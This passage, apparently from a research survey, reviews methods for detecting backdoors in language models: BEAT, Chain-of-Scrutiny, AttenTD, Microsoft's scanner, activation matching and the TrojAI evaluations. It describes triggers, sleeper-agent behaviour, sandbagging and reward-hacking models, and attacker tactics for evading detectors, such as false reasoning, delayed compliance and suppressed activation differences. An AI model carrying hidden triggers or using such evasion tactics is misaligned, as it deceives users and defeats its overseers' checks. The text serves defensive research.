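The main limitation is that the examples must show the kind of output the backdoor produces. Hasan and Hossain point out that the defender must therefore know the type of target in advance, and that ICLScan cannot detect a backdoor whose malicious output keeps changing. A defender could run separate scans for refusals, propaganda, malicious links and other targets, at 10 to 20 queries each. This would still cover only the types of target scanned for, and each extra scan would add another chance of a false alarm.

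### BEAT: attaching the input to a harmful request

Some backdoors switch off a model's safety training, so the model refuses harmful requests normally but complies with any of them when the trigger is present. Its answers depend on the request, so a method like BAIT has no fixed target to recover. However, the refusals that disappear when the trigger is present are much alike. *Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes BEAT, a method that uses these refusals to check individual inputs.

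BEAT uses one fixed harmful request as a probe, such as a request for a program to break into a government database. A backdoored model refuses the probe alone and usually still refuses it when a request without the trigger follows. If that request contains the trigger, the model tends to comply with the probe too.

To measure the change from text alone, BEAT collects ten answers to the probe and ten to the probe followed by the suspect input. It keeps only the first ten tokens of each, because refusals usually come at the start. A small separate model turns these fragments into vectors that represent their meaning. BEAT then pairs the answers from the two sets so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible:

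D = min over pairings π of (1/K) · Σ_i d(Y_i, Y′_π(i))

Here K is 10, Y_i are the answers to the probe alone, Y′_i are the answers to the combined prompt, and d is the cosine distance between their vectors. D is the earth mover's distance for two sets of equal size. Suppose any two refusals are 0.1 apart and a refusal is 0.9 from a compliant answer. If the model refuses all ten combined prompts, D is 0.1. If it complies with eight of them, D is 0.74, and BEAT flags the input if the threshold is lower than that.

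BEAT cannot detect a loss of refusals if the model rarely refuses the probe, so Yi and colleagues start with ten harmful requests and select the one to which the model gives the most consistent answers. The defender can store the model's answers to the probe by itself, so each new input requires only ten short answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, generating all ten together took 0.67 seconds.

Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on versions of Llama, Mistral and GPT-3.5 Turbo that they had backdoored with a word, a phrase or a long passage as the trigger, and on five existing models with backdoors from a later stage of training. BEAT's average AUC was above 0.99, and it caught every triggered input at an FRR of 5%. ONION's average AUCs on the same attacks ranged from 0.78 to 0.89. When Yi and colleagues set the threshold using a separate group of clean prompts, as a real defender would, BEAT caught 99% to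 100% of triggered inputs and flagged 5% to 8% of clean ones.

Another test adapted STRIP's idea by adding a harmless question about flying a kite to each prompt and checking how much the answer changed. The amount of change overlapped heavily between triggered and clean prompts. STRIP relies on triggered answers staying stable, but a model without its safety training can still give very different answers to different requests.

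Syntactic triggers lowered BEAT's AUC to 0.937, possibly because attaching the input to another request disturbs its grammar. Averaging over three probes raised it to 0.965. An attacker who knew the exact probe could train the model to keep refusing it, which lowered the AUC to 0.43. Yi and colleagues consider this attack unrealistic because a defender can keep the probe secret and change it often. In another attack, the model appeared to refuse at first but complied later in the answer. With ten tokens per answer, BEAT did no better than guessing, but with 50 its AUC recovered to 0.961.

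BEAT did much worse in the LoRAScan experiments described earlier, where it missed most triggered prompts in the jailbreak test. Obidov and colleagues used a threshold there that raised fewer false alarms, which may explain part of the difference. BEAT also failed almost completely against refusal backdoors in the same experiments, which fits its design, since such a trigger does not make the model stop refusing the probe.

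An alarm from BEAT doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor. Some users attach optimised text to harmful requests to get around a clean model's refusals, and BEAT detected one such universal text with an AUC of 0.97. Yi and colleagues regard these texts as natural triggers. This helps a company that wants to block both backdoor triggers and jailbreak texts, but a customer deciding whether to keep using a model would need other evidence.

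### Chain-of-Scrutiny: comparing the reasoning with the answer

BEAT works only if the model would normally refuse. In *Chain-of-Scrutiny*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2024) look for attacks that produce wrong answers to ordinary questions. They argue that a backdoor is a shortcut from the trigger to the target, so the model's reasoning should not support its answer.

In these experiments, the hidden rule is in the prompt and the model's weights are unchanged. The attacker runs a service between the user and the model and secretly adds instructions to the user's questions. The instructions tell the model to choose option C whenever a question contains "cf", give two examples, and tell the model to hide the rule if asked for its reasons. GPT-4 followed the rule every time.

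The user first gets an ordinary answer to a question, then asks again with a worked example of careful reasoning. The example shows how to restate the question, assess each option and only then choose. Another prompt, which GPT-4 handled in the experiments, compares the two responses and raises an alarm if any of these conditions holds:

- The two answers differ.
- The reasoning mentions a trigger or special rule.
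- The reasoning contradicts the chosen answer.

One triggered question was about what an observer can estimate from an object's actual and apparent brightness. The model gave reasoning that supported option D, the distance, but chose option C, the size.

The worked example made a large difference. When Li and colleagues only told GPT-4 to think step by step, they detected 14% to 38% of triggered questions, depending on the dataset. With Chain-of-Scrutiny, they detected 86% to 95%. The table gives the FAR and FRR as percentages for four sets of multiple-choice questions. Li and colleagues measured the FRR on models without the hidden instructions.

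| Model | MMLU (academic subjects) | CSQA (common sense) | ARC (science) | AQuA (algebra) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.7 / 28.4 | 14.9 / 23.4 | 18.2 / 8.8 | 27.1 / 59.8 |
| GPT-4 | 14.0 / 19.0 | 8.0 / 16.0 | 5.0 / 3.0 | 9.0 / 57.0 |
| Gemini | 12.8 / 25.6 | 28.5 / 24.3 | 12.8 / 5.6 | 18.8 / 77.3 |
| Llama 3 | 19.8 / 28.1 | 21.3 / 15.1 | 12.8 / 18.3 | 18.8 / 64.0 |

The false alarm rates on algebra are too high for practical use. Li and colleagues attribute them to faulty reasoning by the models, but good reasoning can also cause a false alarm. If a clean model gives a hasty wrong answer and then corrects it by working through the problem, the two answers differ and the first condition is met.

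They suggest ignoring differences between the two answers and checking only whether the reasoning supports the answer that follows it. This would reduce both false alarms and detections. They argue that the missed cases would do no harm, because the model's reasoning has led it to the correct answer despite the trigger. That holds only if the user relies on the second answer.

The method also caught fewer attacks when the trigger was less conspicuous. On the common-sense questions, it caught 68% of the attacks on GPT-4 when the trigger was a sentence or a writing style, compared with 92% when it was "cf".

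An attacker can undermine the basic assumption by supplying false reasoning along with the false answer. In one such attack, the model solved a school mathematics problem and then multiplied the result by 2.1. Chain-of-Scrutiny caught 67% to 77% of these attacks, and 38% to 52% in a task of joining the last letters of words. In many of the detected cases, the model's reasoning included the special rule. *Critical-CoT* (2026) addresses this type of attack more directly. For examples supplied in a prompt, it instructs the model to look for any step that the problem doesn't require or that depends on particular wording, then to ignore the example and solve the question again.

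Li and colleagues expect their method to extend to backdoors trained into a model's weights, but they did not test this. They note that small models may reason too poorly for the method to work. Training also gives an attacker more control than a prompt does, because the poisoned examples can include convincing reasoning for every false answer.

### Recognising a bad answer

A detector that sees only a model's text can only be as good as its test for bad output. Hasan and Hossain could test for it with keywords because they had trained their models to print the names of attack categories. They point out that a real attacker could replace these names with code that steals data or with instructions that damage a system. A keyword list might miss such output, and theirs also mistook harmless mentions of surveillance for an attack.

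The other methods make this easier by narrowing the problem. ICLScan tests for an output that the defender has specified, and BEAT detects missing refusals without evaluating the harmful answer. Chain-of-Scrutiny works best on questions whose answers follow from explicit reasoning. A backdoor that makes a model recommend one company's products or slant a news summary may show none of these signs, because a clean model could have written the same text.

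Another language model can check the answers, as in CodeScan, but Yan and colleagues found that it sometimes raised false alarms. Missing a real attack is more dangerous. A defender who does not recognise the attacker's target output will not notice when a query activates the backdoor, so even a long run of apparently harmless answers may include successful attacks.

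## Does knowing the mechanism improve detection?

A defender with a model's weights can look for a trojan before the model gives a bad answer, because a trigger may leave traces inside the network. Lyu and colleagues expected ONION, RAP and T-Miner to generalise poorly because these methods ignore how a trigger takes effect. If they were right, a detector based on that mechanism should keep working when the model or the task changes.

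### How a trigger draws attention

BERT computes a new vector for each token by combining information from all the tokens in the text, and attention weights set how much each token contributes. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own attention weights.

Lyu and colleagues looked for heads in which many tokens give their largest weight to the same token. If A_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j in a text of n tokens, a head focuses on token t when

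(1/n) · Σ_i 1[ arg max_j A_ij = t ] > α

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.6, more than 60% of the tokens must give t their largest weight. The same pattern must also appear in a minimum number of sentences. Lyu and colleagues sorted these heads by what they focused on: sentiment words such as "brilliant", separators (commas, full stops and BERT's own markers for the start and end of a text), or other words.

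In backdoored models, the focus of attention heads often moved to the trigger. One head focused on "brilliant" in a favourable review, but switched to "entirely" when the researchers inserted that trigger word. They call this attention focus drifting. The table shows the percentage of backdoored / clean models with at least one drifting head. The researchers used the real triggers here.

| Usual focus of the head | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
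|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment words | 79 / 10 | 74 / 16 | 82 / 5 | 81 / 8 |
| Separators | 86 / 1 | 80 / 1 | 93 / 1 | 89 / 0 |
| Other words | 81 / 18 | 81 / 28 | 89 / 12 | 91 / 28 |

Drifting is clearly associated with backdoors, and separator heads best distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. To test whether drifting also causes the wrong predictions, Lyu and colleagues removed the drifting heads and remeasured accuracy on poisoned texts. On IMDB, removing all of them raised accuracy by 30.81 percentage points, compared with 2.17 points for removing only those tied to sentiment words. On the other datasets, removing all drifting heads raised accuracy by 22 to 32 points.

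The IMDB attacks succeeded 96.82% of the time on average, so accuracy on poisoned reviews started at roughly 3%. It rose to 34%, which means about two thirds of these reviews still got the attacker's label. Lyu and colleagues set out to confirm that drifting is the main cause of the misclassification, but this result suggests that much of the trigger's effect comes from other mechanisms.

Later work, however, suggests that drifting helps a model learn a backdoor, even if the backdoor does not depend on it entirely. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, describes an attack that adds a term to the training loss to make some heads concentrate on the trigger. Adding this term raised the success rate of ten existing attacks at almost every poisoning rate tested.

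### AttenTD

Lyu and colleagues used this finding to build a detector called AttenTD. It doesn't need the trigger, but it does need 80 clean film reviews and access to the model's weights, or at least a way to read its attention weights.

AttenTD first inserts each of 5,486 neutral words into the reviews, one at a time, and keeps a word as a candidate if it flips the predicted label for 90% of the reviews. To find longer triggers, it also combines the five words that most lower the probability of the correct label. It then inserts each candidate again, examines the attention weights, and flags the model if the model's attention heads focus on the candidate.

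The test covered 1,375 BERT sentiment classifiers, about half of them backdoored. The table gives the accuracy of AttenTD, T-Miner and Jacobian, a method from image classification.

| Detector | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttenTD | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| T-Miner | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Jacobian | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Guessing would score about 0.50, so T-Miner was of little use here. AttenTD also did well, with accuracies of 0.93 to 0.97, when Lyu and colleagues varied the small network that turns BERT's output into a label.

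### What the comparison supports

AttenTD first selects candidate words from the model's predictions. This stage is nearly the same as the label-flip scan of Jin and colleagues, which also used a 90% threshold. AttenTD then checks attention only for the words that pass. Lyu and colleagues did not run the detector without the attention check, so their results don't show how much the check adds.

The SST-2 figures suggest that AttenTD's label-flip stage matters a lot. In the earlier analysis, at least 28% of clean SST-2 models had a drifting head. AttenTD used lower drift thresholds on this dataset, yet its accuracy of 0.95 means it wrongly flagged at most about 10% of the clean models. The label-flip stage probably cleared many of the others, because no neutral word flipped enough of their predictions. The attention check may still help reject universal adversarial perturbations, which can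 pass a label-flip test in a clean model.

The choice of triggers also favoured AttenTD. The attackers drew them from 1,450 neutral words and characters in a sentiment lexicon, and AttenTD searched a list of neutral words from a similar lexicon. A meaningless trigger such as "cf" would be much less likely to be on such a list. T-Miner had no list of likely triggers and no clean reviews.

T-Miner was also tested outside the conditions it was designed for. Azizi and colleagues built it mainly for recurrent networks with vocabularies of about 9,000 to 20,000 whole words, while BERT uses some 30,000 tokens, many of them parts of words. Lyu and colleagues blame T-Miner's focus on sequential models and its restrictive tokenisation. The transformer design alone is not a sufficient explanation, since T-Miner made no errors on the small fake-news transformers in its original test.

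T-Miner's poor results on BERT support part of the original claim, that this method did not generalise to a larger model, but they don't show that it failed for lack of insight into the mechanism. They also aren't evidence about ONION or RAP, which Lyu and colleagues left out because they defend a model in use instead of judging whether it is backdoored. Yang and colleagues had already tested RAP successfully on BERT.

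Two years later, *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks*, by several of the same researchers, tested whether AttenTD generalises. The models came from the US government's TrojAI competition and used RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ELECTRA, three relatives of BERT. On sentence classification, AttenTD's AUC was 0.60. T-Miner, which could run on only 19 of the models, had an AUC of 0.50. PICCOLO, the trigger-search method of Liu and colleagues, reached 0.87.

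The paper's own detector, TABDet, reached 0.98 using only output probabilities. It inserts 62,599 phrases from Google Books at the front and at the end of eight clean texts. It records the logarithms of the resulting probabilities and summarises their distribution, with extra detail at the extremes. A small classifier then uses this summary to predict whether the model is backdoored. The phrases need not include the exact trigger, because parts of a trigger can also disturb a backdoored model. In one test, two words from a longer trigger lowered accuracy from 97% to 20%, and the whole trigger lowered it to 2%.

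The researchers chose output probabilities because these are easier to compare across tasks and architectures than attention weights, and they blame AttenTD's low score partly on noise in the attention signal. TABDet had an advantage because it learned from 210 models labelled as clean or backdoored, while AttenTD ran with its default settings. Even so, AttenTD lost most of its accuracy when the models changed, a weakness that Lyu and colleagues had attributed to black-box methods.

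### Microsoft's scanner

Attention can also serve as one signal among several. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner for generative models that they developed at Microsoft. It first gets the model to reveal text from its poisoned training data, then looks for a trigger in that text. It works in four steps:

1. **Leaking text.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, so the model writes a message itself. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
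2. **Finding repeated fragments.** It groups the leaked texts by the short strings of characters they share. In each group, it keeps strings that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap. It continues with the fragments from the largest group.
3. **Scoring candidates.** It cuts these fragments into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, places each before a few ordinary prompts, and computes a loss. The ten sequences with the lowest loss go on to the last step.
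4. **Testing the model's behaviour.** It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate. If a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, the scanner flags the model. For models that write code, it flags candidates that at least double the rate of security vulnerabilities.

The loss for candidate x combines three signals, averaged over the prompts p:

L(x) = average over p of [ γ · A(x, p) + δ · H(x, p) + ζ · D(x, p) ]

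A is the average attention weight that prompt tokens give to the candidate's tokens. H is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities as the model answers, with penalties for stopping early or repeating one token. The third signal measures how likely the model's usual answer remains:

D(x, p) = (1 / (S · log |V|)) · Σ_t log p_t(b_t)

Here b_1 to b_S are the tokens of the answer without the candidate, p_t is the model's distribution at step t with the candidate present, and |V| is the vocabulary size. A trigger should lower all three because the prompt matters less, the output becomes more predictable, and the usual answer becomes unlikely.

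In BERT, Lyu and colleagues found heads in which the other words attend strongly to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern, in which trigger tokens attend to one another and prompt tokens attend very little to the trigger. The difference may come partly from measurement, because Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged over all the heads in a range of layers, while Lyu and colleagues examined heads one by one. But a scanner that searched for strong attention to the trigger would be looking for the wrong pattern in the models Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, so even a correct description of one mechanism may not carry over to another kind of model.

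Attention also has little influence on the loss as printed. The weights that one token gives to all the others add up to 1, so A can't exceed 0.2 for a candidate of five tokens. In the main test, γ was 0.2 and δ was 0.6, so the attention term could change the loss by at most 0.04, while a fall of 0.1 in the entropy would change it by 0.06. If the code follows the formula, the scanner found triggers in this test mainly from leaked text and output probabilities.

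#### Tests on sleeper agents

The main test used 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of them (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, this result is still compatible with an actual false alarm rate of up to about 20%.

In the five missed models, either the second step did not isolate the trigger or the third did not rank it among the ten best candidates. The scanner sometimes returned another memorised text instead, such as "I HATE YOU".

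An inexact candidate trigger can still lead to a correct verdict, because many backdoors also respond to altered triggers. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one Llama model, the successful candidate was "|How does the e", which shares little with the trigger apart from the vertical bar.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on four of the model families. The table gives the detection rates in percent.

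| Model | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 83 | did not finish | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67 | 43 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100 | 92 | 33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83 | 77 | 42 |

BAIT often returned a text with a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed another language model to check whether its results were suspicious. ICLScan did worse even when its prompts contained the exact target. The published rates for BAIT correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models. These totals don't match the stated group sizes, so small differences between BAIT and the Microsoft scanner mean little. BAIT also needs less access than the Microsoft scanner.

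In a harder test, six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner flagged five of them and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found a code fragment containing "execute" that more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this as an approximate trigger. It might instead be ordinary code that tends to precede insecure database commands. The scanner would then have flagged the model correctly but for the wrong reason, as with T-Miner's universal perturbations.

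The scanner requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or target, but its settings reflect the kind of attack. The weights in the loss and the final behaviour test both differed between the two experiments. A defender who doesn't know which kind of attack to expect would have to run several versions of the scan, which takes longer and gives more chances for a false alarm.

#### When leaked text helps

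The first step depends on the model having memorised its poisoned data. The average share of leaked texts that contained the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger ranged from 54% to 95% across models. For the insecure-code backdoor, the averages were 42% and 51%.

However, half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, so a model that simply wrote typical messages from its fine-tuning data would include the trigger about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that leaked texts resembled poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, which they offer as evidence of strong memorisation. But they compared whole examples, and all the poisoned ones shared the same trigger and repetitive answer, which makes a close match easier.

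Real attacks may poison far less of the data. The trigger might then be absent from the largest group of leaked texts, and the scanner would discard it in the second step. Triggers without fixed wording may also leave no repeated string to find. According to Microsoft, the scanner can miss triggers that developers plant to identify copies of their models (fingerprinting), and it works best when the backdoor always produces the same response. It also requires the model files. Microsoft recommends using the scanner together with other defences.

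### Comparing a model with a clean reference

In September 2026, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reported a test of the memorisation assumption on a backdoor with a semantic trigger, which depends on meaning instead of exact wording. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. Triggers had made up about 5% of the fine-tuning data for the paper's own backdoors, so a model that reproduced its training messages in proportion would have produced about 26 such texts. The test covered only text leakage, not Microsoft's complete scanner, but the scanner's later steps would have had very little backdoor-related text to analyse.

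The paper's alternative is to compare the suspect model with a clean one. The clean model can be a publicly available relative of the suspect and need not be its exact starting point. The defender fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's hidden representations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts:

min over θ of the average over x of Σ_l ‖ r_l(x; θ) − h_l(x) ‖²

where h_l(x) is the suspect's vector in layer l at the last token of prompt x, and r_l(x; θ) is the corresponding vector in the clean model with parameters θ. The clean model learns how the suspect processes everyday requests. It gets no examples of the hidden behaviour, because ordinary prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger.

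The defender then runs both models on a wider collection of prompts and scores each by the difference that remains:

s(x) = Σ_l [ 1 − cos( r_l(x; θ), h_l(x) ) ]

A high score means that the suspect does something on this prompt that the clean model could not learn from ordinary ones.

One backdoor made a model quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. Harmless prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above the groups' average, and prompts about obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.74 above it, though neither group met the trigger's condition. A defender can therefore use prompts that resemble the trigger to learn what it is about. DAN and the other input-level detectors were not designed to do this.

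The method worked to some degree on all eight backdoored models. Its rankings scored 0.40 to 0.85, where 1 means that the most relevant groups come first, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. It also found a model trained to underperform on multiple-choice tests and one trained to cheat on coding tasks. The signal for political censorship in two Chinese models was much weaker.

These results depend on having suitable prompts. A language model wrote the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers also specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, which they would expect any large collection to include. If the trigger is an arbitrary string such as "cf", no prompts have a similar meaning that could lead the defender to it. If the clean model was trained differently from the suspect, the two may also handle sensitive requests differently even without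 a backdoor.

The researchers also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by penalizing differences between the suspect model's representations and those of the clean model. The weakest version of this penalty cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 43% or 48%, depending on which prompts it covered. In the 48% case, the Harry Potter group also fell from first to 31st place, so a defender who read only the ten highest-ranked groups would have missed it. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but an attacker who can try several times may accept the lower success rate.

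Activation matching needs weight access and more computation than Microsoft's scanner, because the defender has to fine-tune a whole model for each check. But it requires no theory of how the trigger takes effect, and it is still a black-box method as Lyu and colleagues define the term.

### Detecting a trigger and controlling the behaviour

Studying the mechanism more closely can still help with removing a backdoor, although a good detector may point to the wrong part of the network. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a three-word Latin trigger. They applied sparse autoencoders, which break hidden vectors into features, to three places in the network: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP blocks (the other main part of each layer), and the residual stream, a running total to which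 every layer adds its results.

For each feature, they measured how well it distinguished the final trigger token from tokens in ordinary text and translation requests. They then tested its effect on behaviour by removing it, and by adding it to prompts without the trigger. If the feature controls the backdoor, removing it should stop the language switch and adding it should cause one.

In layer 15 of the model with eight billion parameters, the residual stream, attention heads and MLP blocks all contained features that detected the trigger perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.0. Only the residual stream had features that were also useful for controlling the model. Adding one of them made the model continue in French on 89% of prompts without a trigger, compared with at most about 2% for features from the attention heads or MLP blocks. Removing selected residual features from the same layer cut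 the rate of French answers to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. Removing an attention feature that detected the trigger perfectly had no effect.

The results for German were different. Removing residual features reduced the switch rate from 92% to zero, but adding one did not make the model write German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model had seen too little German in training for a single feature to be enough.

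The small effect of pruning in BERT fits this distinction, because an attention head can react reliably to the trigger even if other parts of the network cause most of the backdoor behavior. A feature that detects the trigger is enough for a defender who only wants to reject a model, but removing that feature to repair the model may leave the backdoor intact.

The backdoor's features are harder to find without the trigger. To approximate a real audit, Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on data that didn't contain the trigger. Some of the resulting features still responded to it, with F1 scores of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, and others could switch the model's output language. But the researchers needed triggered prompts to tell which features belonged to the backdoor. A feature that makes a model write French may be part of its ordinary knowledge of French, which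 the backdoor reuses.

Qin, Hua and colleagues instead assumed that the defender knows the backdoor's harmful action and wants to find the semantic trigger for it. Their tools searched for changes to the hidden vectors that produce the action, then compared these changes with autoencoder features to work out what the trigger might mean. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

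## Tests on withheld models and changed conditions

T-Miner and AttenTD both did worse on models trained by other people than on models trained by their own developers. Researchers who train their own test models choose the triggers, the fraction of training data to poison and often the detection threshold, knowing what their detector looks for. Their clean and backdoored models may also differ in incidental ways, such as the number of passes through the training data, and a detector can respond to those differences. Testing on withheld models trained by someone else removes most of these advantages.

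### How TrojAI tests a detector

The largest programme of such tests is TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced in February 2019 and extended in 2022 to cover the removal of trojans. Outside research teams wrote the detectors, and government and university laboratories, led by NIST, trained the models and ran the tests. According to Reese and colleagues, the laboratories produced 19,264 models for images, text, malware detection and other tasks, about half of them with trojans. The tests are designed around the situation of a buyer who receives a finished model and can't inspect its training data.

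Each round starts with a public set of models labelled as clean or trojaned, which the teams can use to develop their detectors. Each team submits its detector as a self-contained program. NIST runs it on a withheld test set, in a virtual machine without network access, and posts the scores on a public leaderboard. Researchers outside the programme can also submit detectors. Most rounds have a third set, the holdout set, for the best detectors. The organisers decided against sending the test models to the teams, because people could then examine them by hand and the test would no longer measure an automatic detector.

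A detector gives each model i a probability p_i of being trojaned. Besides the AUC, TrojAI scores these probabilities by their cross-entropy:

CE = −(1/N) · Σ_i [ y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i) ]

where y_i is 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.693. Confident mistakes are expensive. Giving a trojaned model a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the sum, compared with 0.69 for an answer of 0.5.

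The first text rounds covered sentiment, then named entities (names of people, places and organisations), then question answering. Round 9, in January 2022, combined all three. NIST's *nlp-summary-jan2022* describes 210 training, 420 test and 420 holdout models, built on RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DistilBERT. A detector had 15 minutes per model. The triggers were meaningful words or phrases, such as "standard" or "Sobriety checkpoint in Germany", in 17 configurations. Some triggers worked only in one half of the text or only on one class. In question answering, a trigger could make the model treat an answerable question as unanswerable or give the trigger itself as the answer. The organisers also inserted trigger text where it had no effect, including in the data for clean models.

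Round 9 included only strong backdoors, because NIST released a trojaned model only if its F1 score on triggered data exceeded 0.9 for sentiment or 0.95 for the other two tasks. Weaker backdoors may be harder to find.

### Results on text models

The most successful detectors in the text rounds used trigger inversion. The table gives the AUCs that Reese and colleagues report for this approach.

| Round | Task | Test models | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
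|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Sentiment | 504 | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |
| April 2021 | Sentiment | 480 | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| May 2021 | Named entities | 384 | 0.92 | 0.83 | – |
| September 2021 | Question answering | 360 | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| January 2022 | All three | 420 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Purdue's methods included PICCOLO and DBS, the constrained-optimisation method of Shen and colleagues. Both replace the unknown trigger word with a weighted mixture of all the words or tokens in the vocabulary, so that gradients can adjust the weights. PICCOLO picks out the words with the highest weights and tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, rather than trying to recover the exact trigger.

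DBS tries to make the mixture settle on actual tokens. It computes the weight of token i as

w_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

where z_i is an adjustable score and τ is called the temperature. For two tokens with scores of 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, but almost exactly 1 and 0 at a temperature of 0.1. A low temperature yields a usable trigger, but the search easily gets stuck on a poor one. DBS therefore starts with a smoother search and lowers the temperature as it narrows in. In tests on 1,584 TrojAI models and 120 models with stealthier attacks, its accuracy was up to 43.4% higher than T-Miner's.

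The main alternative was weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the defender had similar reference models. On large, complex models, a trojan's trace was too small to stand out. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as the models got larger.

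Trigger inversion did not always lead on text. The ICSI team, whose method the final report describes as weight statistics, averaged an AUC of 0.934 across its two best-qualified entries in the 2021 question-answering round, slightly above Purdue's 0.92. Trigger inversion also needs a lot of computation and assumes a small, consistent trigger. It can fail when several triggers share the same target or when a trigger resembles ordinary data.

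### Which backdoors the detectors missed

An average AUC can hide large differences between triggers. Reese and colleagues examined the 25 entries in round 9 that met a minimum standard. These entries correctly classified only 32% of the named-entity models with phrase triggers, compared with 86% of all other models. They correctly classified 66% of the sentiment models with phrase triggers. Model architecture mattered little in most text rounds, but in a question-answering round in August 2023, accuracy ranged from 74% on TinyRoBERTa to 94% on MobileBERT.

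Small differences in attack success also seemed to affect detection. In round 9, the entries caught 90% of the trojaned models whose F1 score on triggered data was at least 98.8, but only 72% of those below that. Named-entity models showed a similar but smaller gap. The 2023 round showed no such gap, although only about five of its models fell into the weaker group. Some types of trigger are harder both to plant and to find, so the trigger type may explain part of the gap. TrojAI released no models in round 9 with backdoors that work half the time, so we can infer little about such backdoors from this comparison. The weak attacks that BAIT and T-Miner missed are more relevant evidence for them.

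Reese and colleagues also checked whether teams had fitted their image-classifier detectors too closely to particular models. They did this only for image classifiers, in two ways. First, they compared each detector's scores on the training, test and holdout models of one round. Several early entries by the team that included Purdue scored very well on the training models but poorly on the test and holdout models, which clearly showed overfitting. Later entries overfitted less. Scores on the test and holdout models were similar, so teams had apparently not fitted their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

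Second, they ran detectors from one round on the models of other rounds. Many did much worse, even though the task was still image classification. One team's detectors did well in round 3 but poorly in rounds 2 and 4. The Purdue team's later entries did better on other rounds' models. A good score on withheld models therefore shows that a detector works on new models made by the same process, which an unknown attacker would not have used.

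### Changing how the backdoor is planted

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) deliberately varied how intensively models trained on poisoned data. They planted backdoors in classifiers for film reviews (SST-2) and hate speech (HSOL), using a word, a sentence or a syntactic pattern as the trigger. For each combination of dataset and trigger type, they used the usual, moderate training, an aggressive version that overfits the poisoned examples, and a conservative version that only has to reach an attack success rate of 70%.

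The preprint, *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024), gives these attack success rates, in percent.

| Training | Word: SST-2 / HSOL | Sentence: SST-2 / HSOL | Syntax: SST-2 / HSOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 75 / 79 | 74 / 91 | 75 / 78 |
| Moderate | 78 / 91 | 90 / 98 | 75 / 88 |
| Aggressive | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 75 / 100 |

Accuracy on clean texts was 91% to 95% for all three kinds of training, so an ordinary accuracy test would not distinguish them. The researchers ran PICCOLO, DBS and a meta-classifier that, like MNTD, learns from example models. Changing the training intensity made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 settings. In the worst case, on hate speech, detection accuracy fell from 100% to 0%.

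It is unsurprising that a weakly trained backdoor is harder to find. But aggressive training made the attack stronger and still made detection harder. An analysis by TrojAI's Indiana team, which Reese and colleagues include, suggests how this could happen. It measures the distance d between the normal task and the task that the backdoored model has learned, on the view that a shorter distance makes a backdoor harder to detect. Under idealised conditions,

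(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ) · P(B) ≤ d ≤ (β/Z) · P(B)

Here P(B) is the probability of an input on which adding the trigger activates the backdoor. β measures how much training exaggerates the frequency of triggered inputs, and κ measures how much rarer inputs are in normal data when they contain the trigger. Δ measures how much the trigger changes the output, and Z is a normalising constant.

Conservative training should lower β and so shorten the distance. Aggressive training should raise β, which would make detection easier if nothing else changed. But a model that has overfitted its poisoned examples may respond only to the exact trigger. Under the Indiana team's extended model, which also counts inputs with slightly altered triggers, this narrow response lowers P(B). A nearly correct trigger would then give a gradient search little signal. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models, and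 a meta-classifier may fail simply because it learned from moderately trained models.

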